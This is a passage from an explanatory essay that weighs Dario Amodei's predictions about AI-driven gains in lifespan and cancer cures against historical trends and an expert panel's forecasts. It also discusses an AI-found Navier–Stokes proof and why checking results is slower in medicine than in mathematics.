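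Amodei acknowledges that slowing ageing would require different methods from those that saved children. He argues that a smooth trend is always the sum of very different advances, so scientists would probably find some way to continue it. That is a fair reason to expect further gains, but it supports a figure near 104 rather than 150. He also notes that some turtles live for 200 years, which is good evidence that the laws of physics allow such a long life but doesn't show when people might achieve it.

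His cancer forecast has a similar weakness. He says that death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, so researchers are already on track to eliminate most cancer this century. The recent American pace is 1.5% a year. At that pace, the rate would fall by 78% in a century, and a 95% cut would take about 200 years. Even at 2% a year, a 95% cut would take almost 150 years. To achieve it, AI would therefore have to do more than compress a century of the present trend.

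### What an expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, regularly surveys AI researchers, economists, policy specialists and people with good forecasting records. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports their answers to questions about health, which the institute collected between 16 June and 7 July 2026. Each forecast assumes a particular speed of AI progress up to 2030.

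| Median expert forecast | Latest figure (2023) | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | About 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |

The panel's "rapid" scenario is close to what Amodei means by powerful AI. In 2025, the institute told the panel that the scenario included AI that finishes years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The average expert gave it a 23% chance of happening by 2030. Even if it happens, the median expert expects Americans to gain 16 years of life expectancy by 2100, while Amodei expects people to gain about 70 years within a decade or so. Sixteen years by 2100 is about 0.2 years annually, slightly less than the average annual rise in record life expectancy between 1840 and 2000.

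The panel's forecasts for infectious disease are easier to reconcile with Amodei's. Both could be right, because Amodei forecasts that treatments will exist, while the panel was asked how many people would still die. The panel expected deaths to fall by almost 6% a year until 2050 under rapid progress, and by about 1.5% a year under slow progress. Many forecasters doubted that new treatments would be the main cause of the decline soon, because these deaths are largely due to poverty and weak health systems. Others thought AI might reduce poverty itself.

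These answers also deserve some caution, because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 for decades, and nobody can ever check the forecasts for whichever scenario does not happen. Still, the ten-year gap between the two life expectancy forecasts shows that the panel considers AI important to health but does not expect it to remove every other limit.

### The Millennium Prize problem that AI solved early

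The same panel was too cautious about mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. That year the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, another by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or less.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the problem of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Its computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

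The event was consistent with the panel's 60% forecast, but its timing was surprising. If the chance had been the same every year, 60% over 15 years would imply only about a 6% chance in the first year. One event can't establish that the panel always underestimates the pace of progress, but it is a good reason not to dismiss Amodei's expectations about AI itself, which have so far held up better than many people expected.

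The success in mathematics is weaker evidence about medicine, because a computer can check a proof. A program such as Lean rejects a proof if any step does not follow from the rules. An AI can therefore try an idea, find the error and try again without waiting for anyone, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. But when an AI predicts what a protein does, Hall explains, researchers have to make the protein in a laboratory and test it in a living system.

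Mathematicians can also divide the work. Ten thousand agents can do about a century of continuous work in 88 hours. Researchers can't shorten a 12-week drug trial by enrolling 10,000 patients, because each patient still has to take the drug for 12 weeks. More patients make the result more precise, but some side effects appear only after years.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies validation, or checking whether AI-generated ideas are right, as the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders. Validation will be easier in some parts of medicine than in others. Predicting protein shapes suited AI because AlphaFold could learn from around 170,000 shapes that laboratories had worked out over several decades, and competition organisers could test it on new shapes that nobody had yet published.

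Predicting whether a drug will help patients is much harder to set up in this way. Amodei hopes that AI will produce models of cells and animals accurate enough to make some human trials unnecessary. To trust such a model, regulators would need to see it correctly predict the results of many trials, including failed ones, before those trials finished. The trials would still take years, so the first model good enough to shorten testing could not be used for that until they were done.
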